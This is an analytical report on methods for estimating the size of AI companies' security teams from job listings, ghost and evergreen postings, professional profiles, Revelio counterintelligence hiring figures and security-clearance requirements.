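The most relevant figures come from Greenhouse, whose software Anthropic, DeepMind and xAI use to run their careers pages. Greenhouse can see whether an employer did anything with a job after posting it. According to Quartz, Greenhouse found that 18% to 22% of jobs posted online had no hiring activity. The rate was 38% in construction and 29% in legal work. These figures are stronger evidence than any of the surveys because they come from hiring records rather than opinions.

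An average of about 20% may not describe any particular company, though. Entrepreneur's *‘More Soul-Crushing Than Ever’* reports that about 15% of Greenhouse's clients regularly posted ghost jobs, and that half of that group's listings went unfilled in one quarter of 2024. Companies in the group probably have rates well above 20%, and other companies well below. It is not public which AI companies, if any, belong to the group.

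Ng (2024), in *Why is it so hard to find a job now?*, tried to measure ghost listings using 269,347 Glassdoor reviews of job interviews at 1,199 companies. ChatGPT labelled 2,000 of the reviews by whether they pointed to a ghost listing, and Ng trained a smaller language model, BERT, on those labels to classify the rest. BERT flagged 21% of the reviews, while a keyword search flagged 1.6%.

Ng prefers the 21%, partly because it is closer to an industry estimate of 50%, but there are reasons to doubt it. The model flagged about 75% of all negative reviews. Ng takes this as a sign that it works, but it could just as well be misclassifying complaints from irritated, rejected candidates as evidence of ghost jobs. Ng accepts that some of the flagged employers may have hired somebody better. The method also misses listings that nobody followed up, because only people who reached an interview write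 these reviews.

Ng's comparisons between kinds of job are more useful here than the total. Listings for highly skilled jobs were more likely to be ghosts, and software and internet companies had some of the highest rates. Companies with 1,001 to 5,000 employees had a higher rate than smaller or larger ones. Security engineering at an AI company is highly skilled work, so there is no strong reason to assume its ghost rate is below average.

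The 50% that Ng cites comes from Lisa Simon, chief economist of the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, who said that one posting in five led to no hire in 2018, and one in two in 2024. Her figures include employers who tried hard to hire and found nobody, as well as ghost listings. But q is the share of openings that end in a hire, whatever the reason the others don't, so her measure gives a better estimate of q than a true ghost rate would.

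Surveys of recruiters give high figures too. Fortune (2024) reported one in which 17% of recruiters said that up to three quarters of their postings were not genuine, 21.5% said half, 36% said a quarter, and 18% said less than a tenth. The average is about a third. Recruiters may define "not genuine" loosely, and each recruiter counts equally regardless of how many postings they have.

Another popular figure, that one in three American job listings leads to no hire, rests on a mistake. *The Ghost Job Economy* (Escalera, 2025) derived it from official statistics on job openings and hires. Employers had 7.4 million openings in June 2025 and made 5.2 million hires, a gap of 2.2 million (Allwork.Space, *Millions Of "Ghost Jobs" Haunt The U.S. Labor Market*, 2025). But openings are a stock, counted on one day, while hires are a flow, counted over a month. Dividing 7.4 million openings by a yearly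 flow of 62.4 million hires gives T = 0.12 years, or about six weeks. An economy with no ghost jobs would produce the same statistics if its jobs took about six weeks to fill.

For an AI company's security openings, q = 0.8 is a sensible starting point and q = 0.5 a pessimistic check. A snapshot may contain more ghosts than the published rates suggest, because listings that stay up longer are more likely to appear in it. If 20% of the jobs a company posts are ghosts, and ghosts stay up twice as long as real jobs, then a third of the listings on any given day are ghosts, and the doubling team's estimate falls to 93.

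### Evergreen listings

Evergreen listings are harder to deal with than ghost listings, because they may produce plenty of hires. An employer keeps one open indefinitely because it always wants more people for that role, or because it wants candidates ready when somebody resigns. Ng mentions Allison Giddens, whose company makes aircraft parts and advertises all year because skilled workers are hard to find. Giddens also said that a job site charged $400 a month for three listings, so a company that needed one person could post two extra advertisements at no extra cost. A company that runs its own careers page has even less reason to take down an old listing.

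Ng counts an advertisement as a ghost listing if it only builds a pool of candidates, but not if the job is slow to fill because of strict checks on applicants. Companies vet security applicants carefully, so outsiders may be unable to tell the two kinds of listing apart.

Age is the most obvious sign of an evergreen listing. Anthropic's application security listing was still up 19 months after it first appeared. Few employers take that long to fill one job, so the listing is probably evergreen, meaning the company has hired several people through it or hopes to. But age alone proves little because, as Ng points out, an employer can always answer that good candidates are scarce. Finding the age of OpenAI's listings also requires an archive.

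The wording of a listing can also suggest whether it is evergreen. A company filling one position usually names the team, the system the person will look after and sometimes the manager. A listing for a "security engineer" with broad duties and a choice of levels and offices is more likely to be evergreen. The Anthropic listing's "Staff+" title covers every grade from staff engineer upwards.

A company that repeatedly reposts the same job may also be running an evergreen listing under a series of job numbers. An outsider who merges reposts to avoid double counting should therefore keep a record of them. A job reposted four times in a year with nearly identical text has either been very hard to fill or led to several hires. New employees with the same title on LinkedIn would suggest several hires.

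Evergreen listings should be removed from V once identified, because the formula assumes that a listing closes when somebody takes the job. Suppose that ten of the doubling team's 40 openings are evergreen. The 30 ordinary ones produce 120 hires a year. If the evergreen ones produce no hires, the team has 120 / 1.15, or about 104 people. If they produce six hires a year each, total hires rise to 180 and the team has about 157 people. The original estimate of 139 assumes that each evergreen listing produces four hires a year.

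Some listings are out of date rather than ghost or evergreen. Lee, an expert consulted by SHRM, a professional association for human-resources managers, suspects that these are one of the main causes of the ghost-job phenomenon. Recruiters pay for an advertisement to run for a fixed period and don't bother to delete it once they have hired someone. Lee also mentions jobs already earmarked for an internal candidate. Copies on outside job boards are especially likely to be out of date, which is another reason to count from the company's own feed.

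### Hires that nobody advertises

Some people join a security team without a listing. If a share u of hires is unadvertised, the estimate has to be divided by 1 − u. If a fifth of hires are unadvertised, the doubling team has 174 people instead of 139. If a fifth of listings are also ghosts, the two corrections cancel exactly.

Referrals are the most familiar route, but an employee who recommends a former colleague usually steers them towards a job already on the careers page, which is included in the count. The count misses only referral hires whose jobs the company created for them. This may be common for senior security staff, who come from a small pool and often know each other. Nolan reported in 2025 that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, had hired 20 OpenAI staff for a new company before announcing that it existed. An established company has less need for secrecy,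 but can recruit in the same way.

Companies also run confidential searches, often through a headhunter, when they want to replace a sitting security chief. They may prefer not to advertise some counterintelligence posts either, since spies could learn from a listing what the company is worried about. Not all such jobs are hidden, though, as OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise for investigators. Acquisitions can also add many people in one day. When SpaceX took over xAI, any security staff who came with it joined SpaceX without answering a job listing.

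Transfers from other departments are probably a larger source. An infrastructure engineer who moves to the security team counts as a hire in the formula but may never have seen an advertisement. In a survey by ISACA (2025), 46% of respondents said that more than half of their security staff had come from roles outside the field. Many of those people changed employer as well as career, so the survey does not give a value for u. But it shows that people commonly enter security from other work, and a fast-growing AI company has many engineers who could.

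### What each input does to the estimate

The table starts from the doubling team, with 40 openings, a 15% loss and three months to fill a job, and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Estimated team |
|---|---|
| None | 139 |
| Growth of 27%, as for DeepMind's researchers and engineers | 381 |
| Growth of 152%, as for Anthropic's | 96 |
| Loss of 9% | 147 |
| Loss of 20% | 133 |
| Six months to fill a job | 70 |
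| 80% of openings are real | 111 |
| 50% of openings are real | 70 |
| Two hires per real opening | 278 |
| A fifth of hires are unadvertised | 174 |

Growth changes the estimate by a factor of four, and the time to fill and the share of openings that are real can each halve it. The number of hires per opening is the least certain input, and there is no published estimate of it for any of the five companies. An estimate from openings alone should therefore be a range whose top is several times its bottom.

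### The shortcut

Many people skip all this and multiply the company's total headcount by security's share of its openings. If 3% of the openings are in security, they assume that 3% of the staff are too.

With the shortcut, ghost listings, seasonal swings and unadvertised hires cancel out if they affect every department equally. It also uses total headcount, which is often public when the security team's size is not. It works well for a mature company whose departments all grow, lose people and fill jobs at about the same pace.

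AI companies are rarely like that. Take an invented company with 4,000 staff and 650 openings, 20 of them in security. Security has 3.1% of the openings, so the shortcut estimates a team of 123. Suppose the company grows by 50% a year and fills jobs in three months (T = 0.25), while the security team doubles every year and takes nearly five months (T = 0.4). Both lose 15% of their people a year. The formula gives the right total for the company, 650 / (0.65 × 0.25) = 4,000, but for security it gives 20 / (1.15 × 0.4), or about 43 people, so the shortcut's estimate is nearly three times too high.

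In general, the shortcut overstates a team by the ratio of (g + s)T for security to (g + s)T for the whole company. Since security jobs are slow to fill, and the companies seem to be expanding their security teams quickly after this year's spying cases, it will probably give figures that are too high for now. It would understate the team at a company that built up security early and is now mainly hiring salespeople. For instance, the jump in Anthropic's sales openings that Denain and Hutcheson found shrank other departments' share of openings, whether or not any of them had stopped growing.

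A share of existing staff would be a better multiplier than a share of openings. SignalFire calculated staff shares from career profiles at six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and xAI. Human resources and recruiting made up 9.2% of staff, finance 5.1% and legal 2.3%, but SignalFire gave no figure for security.

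## Counting security staff from professional profiles

Outsiders can count a security team from career profiles, the source SignalFire used to calculate its staff shares. The people in these profiles already have the job, so the count requires no assumptions about growth, departures or time to fill. Outsiders still have to make assumptions about employees who have no profile and about the work of those who have one, because people write their own profiles and some write very little.

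### Making the count

An outsider starts by collecting every profile that names the company as a current employer. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) did this for 403 IT consultancies, looking for people capable of machine-learning research. LinkedIn's paid search tools gave current information but allowed only simple filters and keyword searches. Bright Data, a firm that sells data collected from websites, supplied whole profiles that a language model could read, but some were out of date, and the researchers could not use them for companies with more than 50,000 employees.

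An outsider can also buy finished counts from a workforce data vendor such as Revelio Labs. This saves a lot of work, but the buyer has to accept the vendor's rules for which jobs count as security jobs.

Employer names complicate the count at two of the five companies. Google DeepMind staff can write "DeepMind", "Google DeepMind" or just "Google", and xAI staff can write "xAI", "SpaceXAI" or "SpaceX". Searching for only one name misses people, but including Google or SpaceX also returns the parent company's security staff.

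Some of the people collected don't work at the company. They may have left without adding an end date to their profile, or they may only advise the company or sit on its board. Ma reports that in 2025 Anthropic appointed David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency (NSA), to its national security advisory council. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, sits on OpenAI's board. If any of them listed the post on a profile, they would look like a very senior security hire.

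The outsider then sorts the remaining people by job and adjusts the count for employees without profiles. An example is the invented company with 600 employees and 30 core security staff.

| Step | Change | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles naming the company as current employer | | 590 |
| Second profiles of the same person | −12 | 578 |
| People who have left | −28 | 550 |
| Contractors, advisers and data labellers | −70 | 480 |
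| People whose titles don't suggest core security work | −462 | 18 |
| Product-security staff with misleading titles | −2 | 16 |
| Core staff with vague titles, found through their earlier jobs | +3 | 19 |

The company has 600 employees and 480 of them have profiles, so the coverage rate is 80%. Dividing the 19 core security staff found through profiles by 0.8 gives an estimate of 24.

The same calculation as a formula is

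H = Mp / (rc)

where M is the number of people whose titles suggest core security work (18), p is the precision of the titles (16 of 18), r is their recall among core staff with profiles (16 of 19), and c is the coverage rate.

The estimate of 24 is a fifth too low, even though the outsider made no mistakes, because the calculation assumes that security staff are as likely to have profiles as their colleagues. Only 19 of the 30 (63%) have one here. An outsider can work out the coverage rate for a whole company if it publishes its total headcount, but nobody publishes the security headcount needed to work out the rate for the security team.

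One way to estimate the share of the security team with profiles is to take security staff whose names are public for some other reason, such as conference speakers, and check how many have profiles. Conference speakers probably care more than most about being visible, so this rate will be too high and the resulting headcount too low. It is still better than using the rate for the whole company.

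### How closely vendor counts match company filings

The largest recent test of profile data comes from *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), which studied how the coding assistant GitHub Copilot affected hiring at 5,414 multinational firms with 45 million workers. The paper took its staffing figures from Revelio and compared them with company filings. Revelio's headcounts had a correlation of 0.756 with those in the filings, measured in logarithms, and the yearly changes in the two had a correlation of 0.576.

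A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sources always moved together, and 0 that they were unrelated. Using logarithms compares the sources by proportion, so a 10% error counts the same at a small firm as at a huge one.

If the filings are exact and Revelio's errors are unrelated to firm size, a correlation of 0.756 means that the typical error is 0.87 times as large as the typical difference between firms. If a typical firm in the sample is larger or smaller than the middle one by a factor of 2.7, Revelio's figure for it is off by a factor of about 2.4. By the same reasoning, the correlation for yearly changes means that the typical error is 1.4 times as large as the real differences in growth between firms.

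This probably understates how accurate Revelio would be for an AI company. Many of the 45 million workers must have jobs in which few people use LinkedIn, whereas nearly everyone at an AI company works at a computer. Filings also do not always count the same people as a vendor does.

Even so, agreement across whole large firms is weak evidence about one small team, partly because random gaps in profile coverage cancel out better in large groups. The firms in the sample employ about 8,000 people on average. If each employee has a 70% chance of having a profile, an outsider who knows that rate can estimate headcount by dividing the number of profiles by 0.7. For a firm of 8,000, the estimate will almost always be within about 1.5% of the true number. For a team of 30, it will usually be between 23 and 37.

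Headcounts can also be wrong by a constant factor even when the correlation is high. If Revelio found half the staff of every firm, the correlation would be 1, but every headcount would be half the true figure. Researchers who study changes over time can accept this because the error cancels out when they compare one year with the next, but it matters to anyone who needs the headcount itself.

Counting a whole firm also requires only the employer's name, whereas counting a team requires the vendor to classify people by role. The correlations compare total headcounts, so they don't show how well Revelio classifies roles. Raymond and Dillon's main result needs little classification, because it puts everyone who builds, tests, deploys, secures or supports software into one group of technical workers. Their more detailed results depend on Revelio distinguishing between technical roles. For example,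 among firms that adopted Copilot because of a scheduled contract review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of systems and infrastructure engineers did not change. Those categories are still broad, and counting security engineers, guards or investigators would require finer ones.

Profiles that are a few months out of date can also badly distort a count of a fast-growing security team, though they do little harm to a count of a firm that hires more slowly. A security team that doubles in size and loses 15% of its members each year hires at about 7% a month. Among firms that never adopted Copilot, average monthly hiring fell from 2.7% of staff to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024.

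The Copilot study could use very noisy data because it averaged over thousands of firms. At firms whose contract with GitHub came up for review, technical hiring slowed from about 55 people a quarter to about 51. With errors of this size, no outsider could detect a difference of four hires a quarter at a single firm.

### Sorting people by job

The study by Schons and colleagues is the best guide to what a count of security staff would involve, because it reports error rates for classifying people from their profiles. Two reviewers read 585 profiles and marked each person as a capable machine-learning researcher or not. The team extracted the 100 words most associated with each label from 421 of these profiles. They deleted misleading words by hand, such as the names of companies and cities, because the word "OpenAI" might have led them to classify the company's lawyers as researchers.

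They also prompted language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to judge whole profiles. They tested every combination of word filters and models against the reviewers' verdicts, and combined the three best filters with the best model from each company. The final method found 79% of the real researchers and rejected 92.6% of everyone else.

Suppose that an outsider built a classifier for core security jobs with the same error rates and applied it to all 600 employees of the invented company. It would find 24 of the 30 core staff and wrongly accept 42 of the other 570, for a total of 66. The outsider can correct for the expected errors:

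estimate = (people accepted − 0.074 × 600) / (0.79 + 0.926 − 1)

This gives the right answer, 30, but only because the error rates are exactly right. If the classifier actually rejects 95% of the other staff, it accepts 52 people, and the correction gives an estimate of 11. If it rejects 90%, it accepts 81, and the estimate is 51. A test on 585 profiles is too small to distinguish these rates, because about 430 of the profiles seem to have belonged to people who were not researchers, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 2.5 percentage points either way.

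At a company this small, the outsider can easily fix this by reading the 66 flagged profiles and throwing out the 42 mistakes. Dividing the remaining 24 by 0.79, the share of security staff the classifier catches, gives about 30. This estimate no longer depends on the share of other staff the classifier rejects.

The consultancies had 3.27 million employees, so an error rate of 7.4% would wrongly accept about 240,000 of them, while the study's central estimate of the real number of qualified researchers is 1,121. The estimate therefore depended heavily on *priors*, the starting assumptions about how rare such researchers are. Its 80% interval runs from 252 to 3,165. The study found no qualified researchers in 126 of the 403 firms.

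The method failed badly at some AI companies. It estimated that nine of Anthropic's 2,000 employees were machine-learning researchers, with a range of one to 26. The researchers call this implausibly low and blame priors that they had set for consultancies. They also had no language-model readings of Anthropic's profiles, so they relied on the word filters. The true number must have been in the hundreds, far above the range. An interval like this covers only the errors that the researchers thought to include.

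The method did better for other organisations, giving high numbers for OpenAI and the French AI company Mistral, and low or zero numbers for the clothing company Patagonia and the British Museum. But the researchers add that this happened when they chose suitable priors for each organisation, which comes close to supplying the answer in advance. Anyone who counts security staff at AI companies faces the same problem, because there is no published figure for how common such staff are.

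The 1,121 people are employees of consultancies who could do technical research, though some accounts may mistake them for AI safety staff. The researchers wanted to know whether safety projects could hire these consultancies. To check the profiles, they invited eight firms to a three-day trial, and five earned at least a conditional recommendation. Most counts from profiles are not tested this way, and a count of security staff would be very hard to test in this way.

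### Missing people and extra people

Security staff have more reason than most people to hide their employer. Nextgov's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026) describes how foreign intelligence services, chiefly China's, pose as consulting firms, research groups and recruiters to reach former US officials. Many of the conversations start on job platforms, and waves of federal layoffs have given these services more people to approach. AI companies also recruit former officials, and OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA, according to Constantin. A former intelligence officer who names an AI company on LinkedIn invites this kind of attention.

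Security staff who hide their profiles make a count too low, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. The effect probably varies by role. Application security engineers often speak at conferences and may want recruiters to find them, while insider-risk investigators and former spies gain little from publicity, so a profile count is likely to make a team look more technical than it is. It may also miss guards, though some of them work for outside contractors and would not belong in the count anyway.

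Vague titles also lower the count. OpenAI and Anthropic call many of their engineers and researchers "Member of Technical Staff", which could describe someone who trains models or someone who protects them. A search of job titles misses security staff with that title. Checking people's earlier jobs helps, because a person who spent eight years hunting intruders at a bank probably still does something similar. But it can also lead to overcounting, because a professional hacker who joins an AI company may now test how well its models can hack, which is not core security work.

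Late profile updates can bias the count in either direction, depending on how fast the team is growing. Suppose that new employees take three months to add the job to their profile and leavers take six months to remove it. In a team of 100 that doubles every year and loses 15% of its members, about 19 recent hires are missing and six leavers are still listed, so the count is 87. If the team isn't growing, about four hires are missing and seven or eight leavers are still listed, so the count is 104. Late updates also delay evidence of a sudden expansion, when outsiders are most interested in it.

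An outsider can reduce this error by counting again later. For example, a June 2027 count of the December 2026 team would come six months late, but it should be more accurate than one made in December because more people will have added their start and end dates by then.

Fake profiles make the count too high. Scammers and spies can invent employees of famous companies, and governments may add fake profiles too. The trade magazine Security Management describes a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, which urges the US government to plant decoy profiles online. A decoy that claimed to work in security at an AI company would be particularly tempting to foreign spies, and just as likely to fool a researcher. Probably few such profiles exist, but five would noticeably inflate the count for a team of 30.

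The same magazine has covered North Korea's efforts to place its own experts in Western firms. Someone hired this way holds a real position despite the false profile, so they should stay in the headcount until the company finds out.

Data labellers write and grade the examples that companies use to train models. Many work for staffing firms or as freelancers, and some name the AI company as their employer. Counting them as staff makes the security estimate too low, because they raise the total number of profiles without adding to the number of security profiles. If the outsider in the earlier example had not removed the 70 contractors, advisers and labellers, 550 of the company's 600 staff would have seemed to have profiles. The coverage rate would have risen from 80% to 92%, and the estimated security team would have fallen from 24 to 21.

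Most of these errors make the count of a growing security team too low. An outsider who has taken care to exclude people who have left can reasonably treat a profile count as closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

### Revelio's counterintelligence figures

On 12 November 2026, Reuters published the best-known figures on security hiring at AI companies, which it had compiled from Revelio's data.

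| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

Ma, working directly from the Reuters article, writes that Nvidia "actually hired 16 people", while Huxiu's wording could mean either hires or advertised jobs. Huxiu also reports Revelio's comment that frontier AI companies have only recently begun recruiting for such roles, which fits either meaning.

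The pay figures are weak evidence that Revelio counted job advertisements rather than hires, because listings give salaries and profiles do not. Revelio said that most of the salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000. OpenAI's advertisement for a senior investigator offers $230,400 to $500,000, and Anthropic's for a threat-intelligence engineer offers $320,000 to $405,000, both within that range. However, Revelio could have counted hires from profiles and taken the pay from listings or its own estimates. On balance, Revelio more likely counted hires, because Ma says so outright, but this is far from certain.

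Huxiu's summary dates Anthropic's figure of nine to 2023, but the article itself dates it to "the year before last", meaning 2024. Ma also gives 2024, so the date in the summary is probably a mistake.

The figures for 2026 cover about ten and a half months. At the same pace, Anthropic would reach 38 for the whole year and OpenAI 25. If the figures come from profiles, they probably also omit people who joined in the autumn and have not updated their pages.

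If Anthropic hired 56 counterintelligence staff from the start of 2024 to mid-November 2026, about 50 would still work there if 11% left each year, the rate that SignalFire's data imply for the company as a whole. If 20% left each year, about 46 would remain. These estimates exclude anyone who was already doing this work before 2024.

If they are advertisements, the headcount is lower. Assuming that 80% of the openings are real, that each real opening led to one hire, and that the range of departures is the same, Anthropic would have 36 to 40 of these staff. If only half of the openings are real, it would have 23 to 25. Listings of the same job in several cities would reduce these numbers, and evergreen listings that produced several hires would raise them.

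These jobs seem hard to fill. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs the consultancy Insite Risk Management, told Reuters that demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience. In Huxiu's version, he says OpenAI and Anthropic still can't find enough people, even at these salaries. If that is right and Revelio counted advertisements, the lower estimates are more likely.

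The series also gives a rough growth rate for one part of a security team, which can't be calculated from the published figures for researchers and engineers. If Revelio counted hires, and 11% of the staff leave each year, Anthropic's counterintelligence group grew from about 21 people at the end of 2025 to about 50 in mid-November. If the company already had ten such people at the start of 2024, the group grew from about 29 to 57. Either way, it at least roughly doubled in less than a year. The rest of the security team may have grown more slowly, since spying became a much more prominent concern this year.

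Neither Ma nor Huxiu gives Revelio's definition of counterintelligence, and it may be broad. If each job takes three months to fill, hiring 33 people in ten and a half months would normally mean about ten open positions at any time. Only two of Anthropic's 23 security-related openings in May mentioned threats in their titles, and at least one of those might have been about policing customers. The job board behind that list carries no insider-risk investigators, which explains part of the gap. Anthropic may also have hired people without advertising, or done most of its hiring after May. But Revelio may have included detection engineers or staff who investigate misuse by customers, in which case some of the 33 would not be core security staff.

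Nvidia's 16 hires are a much smaller addition relative to its size than OpenAI's 22, because Nvidia employs many more people. The rise from nine to 22 at OpenAI is in yearly hires, not in the size of its team. To estimate the team's size, an outsider would need a different number from Revelio, the count of current employees whose profiles describe security work.

### Scraping, privacy and what to publish

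Scraping profiles carries legal risk. The best-known American case involved hiQ Labs, which analysed LinkedIn profiles for employers. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that copying pages visible without logging in probably does not break the US anti-hacking law. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, which forbids scraping, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. For researchers in the United States, the main dangers are being sued for breaching the agreement and losing their LinkedIn account.

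European and British data-protection law is stricter in that it covers personal information even when people have made it public themselves. A researcher who compiles a file on DeepMind's security staff in London needs a legal basis for doing so and may have to tell the people in it.

Buying data from a vendor moves some of this risk to the vendor but does not remove it. For one company, the simplest method is to search LinkedIn by hand and record totals instead of copying profiles. Reading a few hundred profiles takes a day or two.

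The people on the list also face a risk that the law doesn't fully address. *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026) describes a 25-year-old Russian whom US prosecutors charged in November with spying on employees of Palantir, a technology company that works for the US military. Authorities say that Russia's government recruited and paid him, and that he followed employees at their homes, tried to photograph their screens in coffee shops, and followed one woman for nearly 30 miles. The FBI found a notebook with ten employees' addresses and an assessment of their strengths and weaknesses.

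A public spreadsheet of an AI company's security staff would show an attacker whom to watch, and each person's earlier jobs would suggest what they protect. The attacker could also use it to choose whom to impersonate in an email to the rest of the company. Outsiders who want to know whether a company takes security seriously don't need a public list of names, so they should publish totals, explain the method in enough detail for others to repeat it, and delete the names afterwards.

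Totals can also identify people when groups are small. If a report lists one insider-risk investigator in London, anyone with a LinkedIn account can work out who that is. Groups of fewer than about five should be merged into a larger category, even if that makes the published figures less informative.

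## What clearance requirements in listings show

Some AI company listings ask for a security clearance, which is a government's decision that a person may see classified information. Most of these jobs involve working with government customers rather than protecting the company from foreign spies.

### How clearances work

The United States classifies information at three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Intelligence agencies restrict some of it further as *sensitive compartmented information* (SCI), so many listings ask for "TS/SCI". The Department of Energy has its own clearances, L and Q, for nuclear secrets. USAJOBS, the federal government's job site, has a filter for clearance levels, which its *Security clearance* help page explains. The feeds from AI companies' careers pages have no standard field for clearances, so an outsider has to search the text of each listing.

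People cannot apply for a security clearance on their own initiative. According to *US Department of State Security Clearance*, a Q&A page on Military.com, State Department officials decide which positions need a clearance and start an investigation only after offering someone the job. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a private company may request a clearance for an employee only if that person needs classified information to carry out a classified contract. It can also request one for a candidate who has accepted a written offer. It must keep requests to a minimum and may not use them to build up a "cache of cleared employees".

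The company itself also needs a clearance, usually called a facility clearance. It cannot apply for one on its own, so a government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it (Code of Federal Regulations, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*). Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide, says the company usually wins or bids for a contract that involves classified information, and a form attached to the contract states the clearance level. The company must be American and free of excessive foreign control. Its senior manager, its facility security officer (who runs the security programme) and the official responsible for insider threats must hold clearances.

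Companies ordinarily get their staff cleared through a government contract, so an AI company can't get its security team cleared just because it fears Chinese spies. Agencies can still give individuals access directly, and the Department of Homeland Security can share classified information with operators of critical infrastructure.

Companies are not allowed to use a facility clearance for advertising or promotion, but they can advertise jobs that require a personal clearance. Job listings are therefore one of the few public signs of a company's classified work.

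### Required, preferred or obtainable

The strictest listings require applicants to already hold a clearance. Anthropic's *Solutions Architect, National Security* (2026), for example, requires an active TS/SCI clearance. For a job supporting sales to government, Anthropic "strongly" prefers an active clearance, so it could still hire someone without one.

OpenAI's *Senior Global Security Investigator* (2026) has the loosest wording on clearances: "an active US security clearance, or willingness and eligibility to obtain one". Huxiu reported in November that the investigator must hold a clearance, which is wrong unless OpenAI tightened the wording after February.

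In practice, "eligible to obtain" a clearance mostly means "a US citizen". In rare cases non-citizens can get limited access, but never to Top Secret material. Neither the applicant nor the company can be sure in advance that a citizen is eligible, because the government decides.

Job boards often overstate clearance requirements. xAI's *Security Engineer, GRC Federal Frameworks* (2026) lists an active Top Secret clearance only as a preferred qualification, but the job board labels the job "Top Secret". That label can't be right, because xAI also accepts green-card holders, who cannot hold that clearance. Another board tags xAI's *Security Engineer* for Microsoft's government cloud as "US Top Secret Clearance Required", although xAI would accept a Secret clearance or eligibility to obtain one. The company's own titles can also mislead. For *Member of Technical Staff Government Cleared*, xAI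 only prefers a clearance or the ability to get one.

### Guarding the company or serving the government

OpenAI's listing for a senior investigator, a core security job, mentions a clearance but doesn't explain why. Reading OpenAI's own logs doesn't require access to classified information. OpenAI may want someone who can discuss classified threats with the FBI, since the job involves working with law enforcement when necessary. It may also see a clearance as evidence that the applicant has already passed a thorough background check.

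Two similar jobs at OpenAI have no such requirement. The listing for an insider-threat engineer does not mention clearances. The *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator* will look into leaks, theft and tampering affecting unreleased products and hardware. This role requires the same eight years' experience as the senior job, but work on classified programmes is only one of several backgrounds OpenAI would accept.

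The jobs that do require an active clearance are mostly ones whose main purpose is something other than protecting the company. Anthropic's solutions architect shows senior officials what Claude can do and builds prototypes for them. xAI's *Frontend Engineer US Government* listing requires an active clearance to design interfaces, and its *Member Of Technical Staff* listing requires an active Top Secret clearance for a cloud infrastructure engineer.

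A listing's department doesn't reliably show what the job involves. Anthropic lists its *Security GRC Specialist, Public Sector* under Security, but the specialist's main task is to get government approval for Anthropic's products, and a clearance is preferred but not required. xAI's federal GRC engineer does similar work on Grok for Government, the version of its chatbot sold to government agencies.

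Industrial security staff fall between the two kinds. They run the secure rooms where employees handle classified material, and they manage those employees' clearances. OpenAI's *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO, Washington DC* is on the company's Corporate Security team and requires an active TS/SCI clearance with a full polygraph. Anthropic has advertised two such jobs, *Facility Security Officer (FSO)* and *Personnel Security Management Specialist*, and xAI has advertised one, *Facility Security Officer*. These last three listings all require an active clearance.

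These staff are best reported on a separate line. They technically meet the definition of core security staff because they protect company premises, but they guard government secrets, and their number depends on how much classified work the company takes on, not on how well it protects its model weights. OpenAI also advertises the Washington job on a second page, as *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO, San Francisco*, with the same duties.

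### What a search for "clearance" returns

A keyword search does not capture any of this. It even returns jobs that need no clearance. For example, xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* listing for a team that serves civilian agencies includes the phrase "no security clearance is required or expected".

The table sorts this listing and the 13 others above that mention a clearance, counting OpenAI's industrial security job once.

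| Wording | Guards the company | Industrial security | Serves government customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active clearance required | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Active, or able to obtain one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Preferred or a bonus | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Not needed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These 14 listings are not a random sample, so the proportions are only a rough guide. But the one job that clearly involves protecting the company is open to applicants without a clearance, so limiting the search to "active clearance required" would exclude it.

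In Epoch AI's count of openings in March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson found ten government sales roles each at OpenAI and Anthropic, covering civilian agencies, defence, and state and local government. Only one of OpenAI's and two of Anthropic's were specifically for national security customers. The researchers did not record how many mentioned a clearance.

Suppose that OpenAI's investigator and industrial security jobs were open at the same time as its ten sales jobs. A search for clearance requirements would return three openings if only the national security sales job mentioned a clearance, and 12 if all ten sales jobs did. Only the investigator job counts as core security, so precision would be between 8% and 33%, and lower if the search also returned engineering jobs serving government customers. If OpenAI had around 20 core security openings, a rough guess from May's listings, the search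 would find one of them, a recall of 5%.

A search of full job descriptions for "security" will also pick up sales and design jobs that require a security clearance, so researchers should check what the word refers to before counting a job.

### xAI, Google and Meta

xAI's clearance listings are mostly for engineers. Denain and Hutcheson found only three government sales openings there, two of them aimed at foreign governments and based in London and Dubai. An outsider who looked only at sales jobs would conclude that xAI did little business with the US government, while the engineering listings show that it was building a team for exactly that.

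xAI also seems to advertise further afield. A recruiter posted one of its government engineering jobs on ClearanceJobs, a site for people who already hold clearances, as *Member of Technical Staff*.

The parent company's careers site is the place to look for clearance requirements at Google DeepMind and Meta. Google sells DeepMind's models, so a clearance requirement for that work would probably appear in a Google listing, next to cloud jobs unrelated to DeepMind. Meta's site has the same problem. A lack of clearance listings under the name "DeepMind" is therefore not evidence that nobody there has a clearance. DeepMind is based in London, and British vetting uses different names, chiefly Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). It also puts more weight on how long a person has lived in the UK, but an employer still has to sponsor the applicant.

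### What the requirement is evidence of

A clearance requirement is weak evidence of the threats a team expects to face, and the rest of the listing is usually more informative. OpenAI wants its senior investigator to specialise in "geopolitical threat domains" and to have experience in fields such as counterintelligence, which suggests a concern about foreign governments much more clearly than the clearance requirement does.

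A clearance requirement is evidence of links with government, but those links need not be sales. Anthropic advertised for a facility security officer to support its work with government agencies on testing for national security risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. This testing is safety research, which falls outside core security.

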